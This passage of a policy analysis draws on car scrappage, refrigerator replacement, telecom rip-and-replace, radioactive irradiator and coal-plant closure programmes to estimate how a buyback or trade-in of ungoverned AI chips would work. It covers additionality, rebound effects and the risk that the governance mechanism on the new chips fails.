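The environmental benefit also depends heavily on the comparison used. NHTSA calculated that the new vehicles used about 34% less fuel per mile than the trade-ins. The saving was only about 10% compared with the vehicles buyers said they would have bought without the scheme, because many would eventually have switched to something more efficient anyway.

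NHTSA estimated that the scheme would prevent about 9.5 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over 25 years. The vouchers cost $2.85 billion, or about $300 per tonne prevented, whereas NHTSA valued the benefit of preventing a tonne at $20. This comparison is harsh because it leaves out the support for the car industry and the savings of roughly $2.7 billion worth of fuel.

However, NHTSA's estimate is based on 598,000 extra sales. If the real number was nearer to Li and colleagues' 370,000, each tonne probably cost more, though perhaps not proportionally more, since a voucher could also persuade someone who was buying anyway to choose a more efficient car. A chip sponsor would likewise know exactly what it paid for each chip handed in, but it could only estimate its cost for each additional retirement, because that depends on what owners would have done without the payment.

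### Schemes that paid only for scrapping

Other schemes simply bought old cars and destroyed them, so they resemble a buyback more than a trade-in. The oil company Unocal ran an early one to show that scrapping old cars was a cheaper way to reduce smog than stricter refinery standards, according to *Scrapping Old Cars* in Access. Unocal then counted the estimated emissions reduction as credit towards the standards its own refineries had to meet.

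When a scheme awards pollution credits, it is much more important that the cars it buys would not have been scrapped anyway. If Unocal bought a car that was already due to be scrapped that month, its refinery could still use the credit to pollute more, and when it did, the air ended up dirtier than if Unocal had done nothing. A chip scheme would carry the same risk if, for example, it let companies exchange old chips for permission to run more unmonitored ones elsewhere.

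Scrapping schemes try to prevent this with eligibility rules. Cars must be in working order, have a valid smog certificate, and have been registered in the region for a minimum period, so that nobody can bring in old cars from outside. The certificate is required because, as Access explains, the owner of a car that fails its smog check could presumably get it repaired, and the inspection programme should then get the credit for any reduction in emissions.

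### Why the cars nearest the end come first

*Determinants of Participation in Accelerated Vehicle-Retirement Programs* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1995) provides the usual model of who takes part. It models how long an owner keeps a car before scrapping it, and uses data from a Delaware scheme to estimate participation. In the model, an owner's reservation price depends on the use they still expect to get from the car and what that use will cost. Since a car about to fail is worth little, its owner is among the first to accept an offer.

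The Delaware scheme offered $500 to selected owners of pre-1980 cars and asked about each car's condition, value and use. Alberini and colleagues used the answers in *Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs* (1996) to study how the price an owner would accept related to the car's expected remaining life. In *Fleet Turnover and Old Car Scrap Policies* (1998), they found that mileage and condition predicted this price well, and that it fell steadily with the car's age.

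To see the effect of the price, suppose a sponsor has to pay the same amount for each car it buys. Five cars have 6 months, 1 year, 2 years, 3 years and 5 years left, and their owners value them at $200, $450, $800, $1,500 and $2,500, respectively.

| Offer | Cars handed in | Years of driving removed | Total cost | Cost per year of driving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2 | 1.5 | $1,000 | $667 |
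| $1,000 | 3 | 3.5 | $3,000 | $857 |
| $1,600 | 4 | 6.5 | $6,400 | $985 |
| $2,600 | 5 | 11.5 | $13,000 | $1,130 |

At $500 the sponsor destroys two of the five cars but removes only about an eighth of the driving. A higher price attracts cars with more life left, but the sponsor also has to pay it for the two that were nearly worn out. If the sponsor could pay each owner what the car was worth to them, it would get all five for $5,450, or $474 for each year of driving removed. No sponsor can do that perfectly, but an inspector can check mileage and condition, and a price based on them would waste less money than a flat one.

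A very old car with only a year left may still be worth buying if it pollutes much more than average, say ten times as much. Cars built before 1980 were a small part of the American fleet but produced a large part of some kinds of pollution, according to Resources' *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality?*. Whether a scheme was good value depended partly on how the cars it attracted differed from other old cars.

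### How the results change as a scheme continues

Sandler (2012), in *Clunkers or Junkers?*, studied a long-running scheme in the San Francisco Bay Area. He used records from the regular emissions inspections that California requires to trace how people had used the cars that the scheme bought. He then compared these cars with similar ones that were not retired early to estimate how much the scrapped cars would otherwise have polluted. This comes closer to measuring additional retirement than the studies of the 2009 scheme do, because it follows the old cars instead of sales of new ones.

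Sandler found that the scheme's cost-effectiveness declined steadily over time. The cars that became eligible in later years may have been cleaner, so that scrapping them prevented less pollution for the same money. Owners may also learn that the offer is always open, drive their cars until they are nearly worn out and then sell them to the scheme instead of the scrapyard. Good results in a scheme's first year are therefore weak evidence that it should become permanent.

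A short scheme gives owners less opportunity to wait, but it can favor those who already planned to buy a replacement. Many of the households that could act within four weeks in 2009 were already about to buy a car. A one-month chip trade-in would probably attract companies that had already planned an upgrade, because few others could choose, finance and install a new cluster so quickly.

### Which chips a flat price would attract

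Car schemes suggest that a flat price for each H100 would first bring in chips that were idle, failing or due for replacement. This is only an inference, because nobody appears to have tested how chip owners would respond.

Suppose the university's 64 servers include 8 that are switched off in a storeroom, 16 that it plans to replace in the spring and 40 that researchers use every day. A moderate offer might bring in only the 24 servers in the first two groups. The sponsor could then report removing 192 chips, although the university's research would continue almost unchanged.

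But that result could be better than it looks. Scrapping an idle car achieves little because the car causes no pollution, but an idle chip could be resold and put to dangerous use. First owners often replace chips well before they wear out, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. The 16 servers due for replacement could therefore have years of use left.

What would otherwise have happened to the chips therefore matters more than how much their present owner uses them. A sponsor gets little for its money if a university would have shredded its servers in the spring anyway, and much more if the university would have sold them to an unknown buyer. As with the family's pickup, the payment may be useful even if the owner would have upgraded without it.

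Unlike a car's, a chip's later years could also matter more than its earlier ones, because better algorithms let it do more work each year. If the gain is threefold a year, retiring a chip with four years left removes 40 times as much potential work (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) as retiring the same chip with one year left. A scheme that collects chips with only a few months left therefore prevents even less work than the number of months suggests. This assumes that the trend continues and that someone would want to use the chip throughout, which is uncertain for old hardware that needs a lot of electricity.

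*How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively* examines whether linking payments to a car's age and emissions would reduce adverse selection. For chips, the sponsor could vary the price by model, condition and recent use. Hoekstra instead suggests offering at least $10,000 to low-income households that would not otherwise buy a car, according to the American Economic Association. The equivalent for chips would be to concentrate payments on laboratories with no plans or money to upgrade. A trade-in would give them a reason to retire chips they would otherwise keep running for years.

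### Data that would reveal additional retirements

Smog inspections gave Sandler a history of each car from before the scheme existed. The nearest equivalent for chips would be logs showing which servers ran jobs, how long they ran and how often they failed. Universities usually keep such logs for shared clusters. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could provide similar records for the companies that use it, if they agreed to share them. A sponsor should ask for at least a year of records from before it announced the scheme, because an owner who knows about the payment can run jobs on idle servers to make them look useful.

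Purchase orders and budgets would show whether an owner had already decided on a replacement. If a university had ordered new servers in March and the sponsor announced the buyback in May, the payment did not cause the upgrade. Leases and contracts with recyclers or brokers would help show where the old servers were going next. For owners without such contracts, the sponsor could look at what they had done with their previous generation of chips.

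None of these records shows directly what would have happened without the offer, so the sponsor also needs a comparison group. It could compare owners who bought their chips just before the eligibility date with owners who bought just after, much as Hoekstra and colleagues compared households. A better method would be to make the offer to a random selection of owners first and to the rest later.

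Suppose 200 similar laboratories have 100 chips each, and the sponsor makes the offer to half of them. After three months, the laboratories with the offer have handed in 4,000 chips and the others have retired 500, so the scheme seems to have produced 3,500 additional retirements. After two years, however, the totals might be 8,000 and 7,000, because many of the laboratories without the offer have upgraded. The difference would then have fallen to 1,000, although the sponsor would also have kept the other 2,500 chips out of use for part of that time.

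This works only if the sponsor defines a retired chip as one that has permanently stopped working or gone into secure storage. Chips that laboratories in the comparison group sell to a broker are still part of the installed base, and counting them as retired would make the scheme look less effective than it is. Researchers would have to trace serial numbers through the resale market, where records are likely to be poorest. They would also need many owners of similar size. A few cloud companies hold so many chips that one company upgrading early could change the trial's result, so the method suits universities and small businesses better than the largest owners.

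## Whether replacement delivers the expected reduction: evidence from refrigerator schemes

A trade-in scheme can retire old machines that would have stayed in use and still achieve a smaller reduction than expected, because the result also depends on how much the new machines consume. A family that swaps a small old refrigerator for a large new one with an ice dispenser may save very little electricity. Appliance schemes are useful for studying this problem because electricity companies meter every household, so researchers can compare the savings officials predicted with the actual savings.

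### Mexico's replacement programme

*Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) reports that from 2009 to 2012 the Mexican government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. An earlier version of the study, *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (2012), describes the programme in more detail.

The old appliance had to be at least ten years old and in working order, and the household had to buy a new one of the same type. The new model had to beat Mexico's efficiency standard by at least 5%. A new refrigerator had to hold 9 to 13 cubic feet and could be at most 2 cubic feet larger than the old one. When the shop delivered the new appliance, it took the old one away and sent it to a recycling centre, where workers dismantled it.

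Households could take a cheap loan and, depending on their past electricity use, get a cash grant of about $140 or $80. Those that used less electricity qualified for the larger grant, because the government wanted to help poorer families, while the heaviest users could get only the loan. Most households also qualified for about $30 towards transport and disposal. About nine in ten replacements were refrigerators.

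The World Bank had predicted large savings from a nearly identical scheme, and both the Bank and the consultancy McKinsey expected the replacements to pay for themselves. To check, Davis and colleagues obtained two years of bills for all of Mexico's residential customers, more than 25 million, and matched 957,080 participants to their bills. They then compared the change in each participant's electricity use with the change in households that had not replaced anything. In one comparison, they chose from each participant's ten nearest non-participating neighbours, so that both homes had the same weather, and picked the one with the most similar earlier use.

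| Appliance | Predicted change per year | Measured change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 481 kWh less | 134 kWh less |
| Air conditioner | 1,200 kWh less | 92 kWh more |

The refrigerator result looks solid. Participants' electricity use was almost flat in the months before the exchange and fell sharply when the new refrigerator arrived, while their matched neighbours' use did not. Estimated savings ranged from 9 to 13 kWh a month, depending on the comparison group.

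Davis and colleagues put the cost, excluding administration, at $0.25 per kWh saved for refrigerators and $0.30 for the programme as a whole. These figures assume that the programme brought each replacement forward by five years. If it was ten years, the overall cost falls to $0.17. American utilities report spending about $0.03 per kWh saved on their own efficiency programmes, though economists have long suspected them of overstating the savings. In the published version, Davis and colleagues put the cost of preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide at over $500, which is even higher than the cost for American car vouchers based on NHTSA's figures.

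### Why the savings fell short

A new air conditioner costs less to run, so a family that used to switch it on only during the hottest nights may now run it every evening. Economists call this the rebound effect. The new models were also quieter and had thermostats and remote controls, which gave people more reason to use them. The measured increase in electricity use fits this explanation, since it was about 15 kWh a month in summer and almost nothing in winter.

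Refrigerators leave less room for rebound because most people already run them all day. Size and features explain part of the shortfall. Each extra cubic foot adds about 10 kWh a year, and an in-door ice dispenser adds about 80. A household that bought a model 2 cubic feet larger with an ice dispenser would save about 100 kWh less a year, but the average shortfall was nearly 350 kWh. Some shops probably sold larger models than the rules allowed, but this seems unlikely to account for the rest.

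More likely, the old refrigerators used less electricity than the World Bank had assumed. Households that replaced one used only about 150 kWh a month in total, or 1,800 kWh a year, so the prediction implied that a new refrigerator alone would cut their use by more than a quarter. Some of the old refrigerators probably didn't work at all, since the shops that had to check them lost a sale whenever they turned a customer away.

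The programme also replaced relatively young refrigerators. Their average age was 13 years, and almost 70% were between 10 and 14. The grants probably made this worse, because the larger payment was limited to households that used less electricity, and those with very inefficient appliances were more likely to exceed the limit. Refrigerators replaced in 2011 saved less than those replaced earlier, perhaps because the owners with the most to gain had joined first. Sandler's study of old cars in California found a similar decline.

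The air conditioner result may not reflect the effect of the programme itself. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* examined rebates in Northern California and found that households that took one used 7.2% more electricity on average, but a follow-up survey suggested that this reflected the purchase of a new appliance rather than the rebate. A Mexican family with a new baby or a higher income might likewise have bought an air conditioner and used more power without the programme. Even so, a saving close to the predicted 1,200 kWh would have been hard to miss.

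### Who would have replaced anyway

The size of the Mexican grant changed abruptly at certain levels of past electricity use. *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs* (Boomhower and Davis, 2014) used these thresholds to measure how much the size of the grant affected participation. Like Hoekstra and colleagues' study of car vouchers, it compared households just on either side of a threshold. One threshold for air conditioners was 500 kWh a month, and households just below it could get a larger grant. If the extra money persuades many people to take part, participation should be clearly higher just below the threshold than just above it.

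The 2013 draft *Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies* describes the method and early results. It gives the grants as $170, $110 and $30, apparently including the disposal payment. When the grant for an air conditioner rose from $110 to $170, the number of participants rose by only 21%. At the four main thresholds, more than 70% of households would have joined for the smaller amount.

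On these numbers, the larger grant looks very expensive. Suppose 100 households accept a grant of $110, for a total of $11,000. At $170, 121 households accept, for a total of $20,570. The extra 21 households therefore cost $9,570, or about $456 each, while the average air conditioner bought through the programme cost $406. The government could have spent less by giving those 21 households free air conditioners, if it had known who they were.

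The method would fail if households could cut their electricity use to get under a threshold. Boomhower and Davis found no unusual concentration of households just below any threshold, which makes sense because the grant depended on past bills and the formula was complicated.

Boomhower and Davis conclude that about half of all participants would have replaced their appliance without a subsidy. This is less certain than the effect of a larger subsidy, because nearly all of them were offered a subsidy and what they would have done without one has to be estimated.

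Sales figures suggest a larger effect. Davis and colleagues estimate that Mexican shops sold about 1.4 million more refrigerators in 2009–2011 than the earlier trend implied, nearly as many as the programme replaced. A manufacturers' association put the extra sales at 900,000, or about 60% of the replacements. Both estimates rest on guesses about national sales without the programme, so the comparison of near-identical households deserves more weight.

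If half the refrigerators would have been retired without the programme, so that replacing them saved no additional electricity, the cost of each kWh saved would double to about $0.50. The true cost is probably lower because Mexico has an active second-hand market, and many of the old refrigerators would have been used in another home if the programme had not destroyed them.

American rebates for new appliances seem to have had even less effect. In *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, Houde and Aldy (2017) studied a programme that Congress funded in its 2009 economic stimulus. They found that 70% of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought the appliance anyway, and another 15–20% had only delayed the purchase by a few weeks. The rebates also led buyers to choose higher-quality models that used more energy. In a summary of the study, Houde and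 Aldy put the cost at $0.21 to $1.10 per kWh saved.

Most American rebate schemes of this period did not require the buyer to give up the old appliance. A family could collect the money, put the new refrigerator in the kitchen and keep the old one running in the garage.

### Collecting the second refrigerator

Some North American utilities pay households a small sum for the spare refrigerator in the garage and collect it for free. *Refrigerator Recycling* (Bruchs 2011) lists three aims for these schemes: persuading people to stop running second refrigerators, to hand over the old one when they replace a refrigerator, and not to pass it on to another household.

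Without such a scheme, throwing a refrigerator away may not retire it. Cities and shops usually hire contractors to dispose of old appliances, and the contractors often refurbish and resell them (an estimated 25%), according to EPA's *Communicating RAD Program Benefits* (2022).

Evaluators therefore have to estimate what would have happened to each unit without the scheme. National Grid, a utility, published such estimates for 272 refrigerators and 133 freezers in New York. A California Public Utilities Commission evaluation assigns a saving to each possible outcome and treats a unit as a "free rider" only if the owner would have discarded it anyway. In the Pacific Northwest, the Regional Technical Forum's *Refrigerator/Freezer Decommissioning* measure counted only working units and included the effect on the second-hand market. The forum has since deactivated the measure. Keeling and Bruchs's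 *Refrigerator Recycling Evaluation Protocol* provides a national method.

A hypothetical example shows why the paths matter. Suppose a utility collects 100 working refrigerators, and half the people who would have got one of them second-hand instead find another old refrigerator that would otherwise have been scrapped.

| What would have happened | Refrigerators | Fewer old refrigerators running because of the scheme |
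|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps it plugged in | 40 | 40 |
| Owner keeps it unplugged | 5 | 0 |
| Owner sells it or gives it away | 35 | 17.5 |
| Contractor refurbishes and resells it | 5 | 2.5 |
| Contractor scraps it | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The utility has collected 100 refrigerators and taken 60 out of use. If it had given no credit for any sale, gift or disposal, it would have claimed only 40.

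Replaced chips can follow the same paths as replaced refrigerators. A university that has bought new servers might keep the old chips for student projects, leave them in a storeroom, sell them to a broker or send them to a recycler. A sponsor should not assume that chips sent to a recycler have left the installed base. And if a sponsor buys the university's chips but the broker's customer finds others that were about to be shredded, the purchase changes which chips stay in use, not how many.

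Servers that an owner has already replaced could be fairly cheap to collect, since nobody's work depends on them. Free removal and certified data wiping might persuade some laboratories as much as cash would.

### Eight old chips for eight new ones

A trade-in for chips would probably lead to larger replacements and heavier use, as Mexico's refrigerator scheme did. In Mexico, both added to the electricity use that the scheme was meant to reduce. With chips, they would add to governed computing rather than to the ungoverned computing that the trade-in is meant to reduce. How much the extra capacity matters depends on whether the governance mechanism works.

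If the sponsor replaces the eight H100s in one of the university's servers with eight governed chips, each four times as fast, the server's ungoverned capacity falls from 8 H100-equivalents to zero, but its total capacity rises from 8 to 32. Researchers who used to wait for a free chip will run larger experiments, just as Mexican families ran their new air conditioners for longer.

If the mechanism holds, this is a success for a sponsor who cares only about ungoverned capacity. If someone disables it, the university has 32 ungoverned units instead of 8, and the sponsor has paid for the fourfold increase.

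Let *r* be the trade-in ratio, meaning the new capacity an owner receives for each unit surrendered, and *p* the probability that the mechanism fails. Expected ungoverned capacity after the exchange is *rp* times what it was before, so it falls only if *p* is less than 1/*r*. The table shows the result for eight surrendered H100s.

| New chips received | Trade-in ratio | Expected ungoverned capacity if failure is 10% likely | 25% likely | 50% likely |
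|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 16 |

If each old chip is exchanged for one new chip, a 25% chance of failure cancels the expected benefit. If the new chips were ten times as fast, a 10% chance would cancel it.

Refrigerator replacements fall short one household at a time, but identical chips share the same weaknesses, so a method for disabling the controls on one may work on all of them. Suppose 1,000 owners each exchange eight H100s on these terms, and there is a 10% chance that someone publishes such a method. Expected ungoverned capacity falls from 8,000 units to 3,200, but that is the average of a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 32,000. A government worried about one very large secret training run might prefer the original 8,000, spread over 1,000 owners, although the exchange would at least give it a recent list of who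 has the new chips.

Whether the mechanism works also depends on what the sponsor wants from it. If the aim is to prevent a forbidden training run on campus, the probability of failure is effectively 100%, because even a working location check can't stop one. The exchange has also quadrupled the capacity available for such a run.

### What the owner would have bought anyway

This arithmetic makes trade-ins look worse than they are if the university would have bought the new chips anyway. Without the scheme, it would have had 32 governed units and might have kept the 8 old ones too, as a household might keep its old refrigerator in the garage. The trade-in removes those 8 without adding any. Even if the mechanism later fails, there are 32 ungoverned units instead of 40.

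Suppose the old chips would otherwise have stayed in use, and let *a* be the share of new capacity that owners would not otherwise have bought. The exchange then reduces expected ungoverned capacity when *p*, the mechanism's chance of failing, is less than 1/(*ar*). If the ratio *r* is four and half the new capacity is additional, *p* must be below 50%. A sponsor who wants to retire old chips without adding capacity should therefore look for owners who have already ordered replacements but have not decided what to do with the old servers.

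### Exchanging equal computing capacity

The sponsor could instead give the university two new chips for its eight old ones, keeping total capacity at 8 H100-equivalents. If the mechanism fails, ungoverned capacity returns to its starting level, so the exchange can't increase it. At an illustrative price of $40,000 per new chip, the sponsor also pays only $80,000 instead of $320,000.

The university may find this a poor offer. It would get no more computing power than it had, although two new chips should use less electricity than eight old ones. Eight students who each had their own chip would have to share two, and some programs would need rewriting. Very small owners are even harder to serve, because someone with three H100s is owed three-quarters of a new chip. The sponsor could instead offer them credit for time on a shared cluster, which would leave them with no chips of their own.

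A chip sponsor could also set a limit between the two extremes. Mexico let a household's new refrigerator be up to 2 cubic feet larger than the old one, and a sponsor could allow, say, one and a half times the old capacity. Expected ungoverned capacity would then rise only if the mechanism had more than a two-thirds chance of failing. Someone other than the seller should check the limit. In Mexico, shops were responsible for enforcing the size rules, and Davis and colleagues doubt that they always did. Boomhower and Davis explain that shops had no discretion over the size of the grant, however, because a central website calculated it from each household's electricity bills.

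A limit on the trade-in ratio restricts only the chips the sponsor pays for. A university that receives two subsidized chips can still buy six more with its own money, and if it had already budgeted for eight, the subsidy makes that easier. Keeping total capacity constant would require a legal cap on what each owner may hold, separate from the trade-in's terms.

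## How firms and institutions respond to payment for retiring equipment

Most AI chips belong to companies, universities and public bodies, whereas most owners in the gun, car and refrigerator schemes were households. A firm usually knows what a machine earns and can hire someone to fill in the forms, but it may be unable to give the machine up until a replacement is running. Governments have paid firms and institutions to give up telecom equipment, radioactive medical devices, coal-fired power stations and fishing boats.

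### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The closest precedent for a chip trade-in is an American programme known as "rip and replace". It pays smaller telecom carriers to replace working equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE with equipment from other suppliers, because US lawmakers consider the Chinese equipment a national security threat.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, runs the programme under a 2019 Act of Congress. Most of the figures here come from the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). According to the summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*, only carriers with 10 million customers or fewer can apply, and those with 2 million or fewer get priority.

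A carrier that accepts federal reimbursement takes on a legal duty to remove all the listed equipment by a deadline, and must promise not to buy more of it, even with its own funds. If it breaks the rules and does not correct the violation, it must repay all the money and can lose access to other federal telecom subsidies, which many rural carriers depend on.

The FCC reimburses the reasonable cost of removing, replacing and disposing of the old equipment, rather than setting a price for it. Applicants estimate these costs from an official price catalogue or supply their own figures with evidence. They then submit invoices, and reviewers ask whether the expense is normal for such a switch, what the alternatives cost and how the new equipment's capabilities compare with those of the old. The comparison of capabilities serves the same purpose as Mexico's limit on the size of a new refrigerator.

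Fewer than one payment in a thousand has been found improper, but that figure covers only payments that the rules did not allow. If a carrier was going to replace an ageing Huawei antenna that year anyway, its invoice would probably still be valid, and the programme would have paid for a retirement it did not cause.

#### The shortfall

Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. The FCC later approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, so the money covered less than two-fifths of them. The FCC gave each smaller carrier part of what it needed and turned down Level 3, a larger one, for lack of funds.

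In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The smaller carriers were promised their full costs, and most had until 8 May 2026 to finish. Level 3 received about 30% of its costs and has until May 2027. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, after a radio spectrum auction raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

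Spreading too little money over every applicant works badly when the job is hard to divide. A carrier with money for two-fifths of its towers may not want to start work it can't pay to finish. Retiring chips is easier to divide, since a university with the same share of funding could hand in 26 of its 64 servers, removing 208 chips. A chip buyback sponsor could therefore handle a shortfall better than the FCC did, provided owners didn't hold back their servers in the hope of a fuller payment later.

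#### Late completion

By mid-June 2026, five weeks after the main deadline, carriers had certified that work was complete on 53 of the 126 priority projects (42%). Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares this with 13 in December 2025. The comparison probably overstates the speed-up because, according to the outlet's other articles, those 13 had started the final paperwork, and only 22 had reached that stage by June. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, about 30% of the original estimates.

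In May, the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months to remove and replace equipment. Half of them blamed supply problems and seven blamed permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). One carrier in Alaska had to bring in materials by barge and then helicopter, and another company found a migratory bird's nest on a pole. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, reports that four more carriers got extensions in June and mentions a second bird's nest.

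A chip trade-in would face the same supply problem as the carriers' equipment replacement programme. About 35% of carriers reported difficulty getting replacement equipment in their latest updates, up from 17% six months earlier. Some mentioned growing competition for it, as would be expected when the programme gave most of them the same year to finish. A chip trade-in would send owners to a few manufacturers at once, and those manufacturers may prefer to serve their largest customers first.

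Regulators also have to decide which reasons for delay to accept. A Texas school district asked for three more months because of a worldwide shortage of computer memory. The FCC refused because the district had not explained how the shortage stopped it from finishing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026). The sponsor of a chip trade-in program could avoid many such disputes by counting each owner's deadline from the day the replacement arrives.

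#### Proof of disposal

Utah Broadband admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment, and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC has also proposed a $14,000 penalty for Stealth Communications, which it says refused to let inspectors into two sites.

Each of these sums is less than half of what one H100 cost in 2025. They may be enough to make a small carrier keep better records, but penalties that small would not deter someone from reporting 50 chips as destroyed and selling them. The FCC's power to reclaim the whole reimbursement is a better model. A chip sponsor could also collect the hardware itself, or withhold payment until it has matched every serial number.

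### Replacing radioactive blood irradiators

Hospitals and blood banks irradiate some blood before transfusion to prevent a rare but usually fatal reaction in vulnerable patients. Many have used machines that contain caesium chloride, a radioactive powder that a terrorist could scatter with explosives in a "dirty bomb". X-ray machines can do the same work without radioactive material.

Since 2015 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has helped owners replace caesium irradiators with X-ray machines. *Radiological Security Through Cesium Irradiator Replacement in the United States*, by Garrison, Itamura and colleagues, describes the terms. The NNSA removes the caesium machine for free and typically pays half the price of the X-ray machine. It pays only after the old machine is gone and the new one works. Because its budget is limited, it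 ranks volunteers partly by how radioactive the source is, where it is and how well the owner guards it.

The free removal is worth more than the cash. In *Office of Radiological Security*, Hirsch (2025) values removal at $500,000 per machine. An X-ray blood irradiator costs about $270,000, according to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021), so a cash payment of half the price is about $135,000. Disposal would have cost the University of Connecticut's health centre roughly $580,000 for each of its three machines, according to UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer*.

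The programme had replaced 62 machines by October 2018. By July 2025 the NNSA had eliminated 373 blood irradiators and 273 research irradiators. Owners had given up or contracted to give up 94% of the country's caesium blood irradiators by February 2026, according to NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026). Congress wants them all gone by the end of 2027 but has kept the programme voluntary.

#### Why a voluntary offer worked

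This is the best evidence that payment can succeed without a ban, and it contrasts sharply with the American gun buybacks. But owners of old irradiators are in an unusual position, because an unused machine has little value and costs half a million dollars to dispose of. Free removal is therefore a large benefit to them. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, many owners of unused radioactive sources store them because they have little incentive to do anything else.

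If an owner could sell an H100 for $10,000, a buyback sponsor would have to match that price before offering anything towards a replacement. Free collection might still persuade a university to hand over failed servers from a storeroom, but removing those chips matters least.

The NNSA also knew whom to approach, because owners need a licence for a source of this size. No similar register exists for chips, which is another reason to start by requiring owners to report them, even if surrender stays voluntary.

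Some of the hospitals would have switched without the money. Garrison and colleagues credit the switch to better X-ray machines and stricter security rules as well as the programme. Norway's government told hospitals to replace their caesium machines after the terrorist attacks of July 2011, and they had replaced all 13 by 2015. None of these sources estimates how many American replacements would not have happened without the programme.

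#### Why some owners held back

The first X-ray irradiators broke down often, and several blood banks bought a spare or arranged to use a neighbour's. A redesigned model that US regulators approved in 2009 was much more reliable. The American Red Cross began switching in 2017 and had removed 27 caesium machines by April 2021. Its new machines had needed very few major repairs. Mount Sinai in New York was willing to switch but still took nine years to replace all its blood and research irradiators.

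Research laboratories have been harder to persuade than blood banks. In July 2025 the share of caesium machines eliminated or under contract was 61% for research, against 91% for blood. A blood bank only needs an X-ray machine to deliver the dose that the US Food and Drug Administration specifies. A biologist with ten years of results from a caesium machine has to show that new results are comparable with the old ones, which takes experiments the laboratory may have no money for. X-rays also penetrate less deeply, which can affect studies of animals larger than mice.

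Cost is another obstacle when the old machine still works. The owner has already paid for it, so a new technology can be the cheaper choice for a first-time buyer but a poor deal for someone whose machine has years left, as the National Academies point out. Similarly, a university that would choose governed chips for a new cluster may see no reason to replace 512 working H100s.

The NNSA dealt with part of the problem by letting some institutions run the old and new machines side by side for weeks or months. The sponsor of a chip trade-in program could do the same so researchers could check that their programs gave the same results on the new hardware. The sponsor would also have to pay for the space and electricity, and accept that the owner would temporarily have more computing capacity than before or after the trade-in.

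A program with a high participation rate can still miss an important owner. According to *GAO finds serious faults with radiological security*, 14 medical facilities declined security upgrades offered under an earlier NNSA scheme. One was a hospital that local police considered high-risk, and it declined partly because of cost. The NNSA can rank sites by danger only among those that volunteer, and it can't require the others to take part.

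### Germany's tenders for closing coal plants

Germany used a reverse auction to decide which coal plants to pay for closing and how much to pay them. In a reverse auction, the bidders are sellers and the lowest bids win. Under a 2020 law, operators of hard-coal plants and small lignite plants bid the payment they would accept to stop burning coal. The Bundesnetzagentur, the national network regulator, accepted the cheapest offers until it had the capacity it wanted. Each winner received the amount it had asked for.

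When there were more bids than needed, the regulator ranked them by price per tonne of carbon dioxide, dividing each bid by the plant's average yearly emissions per megawatt of capacity. Suppose a modern plant emits 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour and runs 5,000 hours a year, while an old one emits 1 tonne and runs 2,000 hours. The modern plant emits 4,000 tonnes a year per megawatt and the old one 2,000. If their bids are €60,000 and €40,000 per megawatt, the modern plant's price per tonne is €15 and the old plant's is €20, so the modern plant wins despite its higher bid.

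| Round (date of results) | Capacity sought | Capacity accepted | Accepted bids per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (December 2020) | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €6,047–€150,000 |
| Third (July 2021) | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €0–€155,000 |
| Seventh and last (August 2023) | 542 MW | About 280 MW | €45,000–€85,200 |

The first round worked well as an auction. It paid an average of €66,259 per megawatt, against a legal maximum of €165,000, and about €317 million in total, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Paying every winner the maximum would have cost €790 million.

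Germany's third coal phase-out tender attracted too few bids, so every bidder won, including the most expensive. The average bid rose to €102,799, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). A bidder who expects too few bids has no reason to ask for less than the maximum. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, favour auctions over negotiation because the operator knows what closing will cost and the government doesn't, but they stress that an auction needs enough competition to reveal that cost.

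#### The falling maximum and the ban behind it

The maximum payment fell over time, which gave operators a reason to bid early, as Modern Power Systems explains. If an operator expects a profit of €20,000 per megawatt from running for another year, but waiting will cut the payment it can get by €30,000, it does better by closing now. The two-phase gun buyback in New South Wales instead rewards some owners for waiting.

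Operators also faced a ban without compensation. If a round attracted too few bids, the regulator could order the oldest plants to stop burning coal until the country met that year's target. The last round fell short by 262 megawatts, but the next plant on the list had a capacity of nearly 780 megawatts. Its owner, EnBW, must stop burning coal there 30 months after the order and will receive no compensation, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). The regulator has ended the tenders and will rely on such orders alone.

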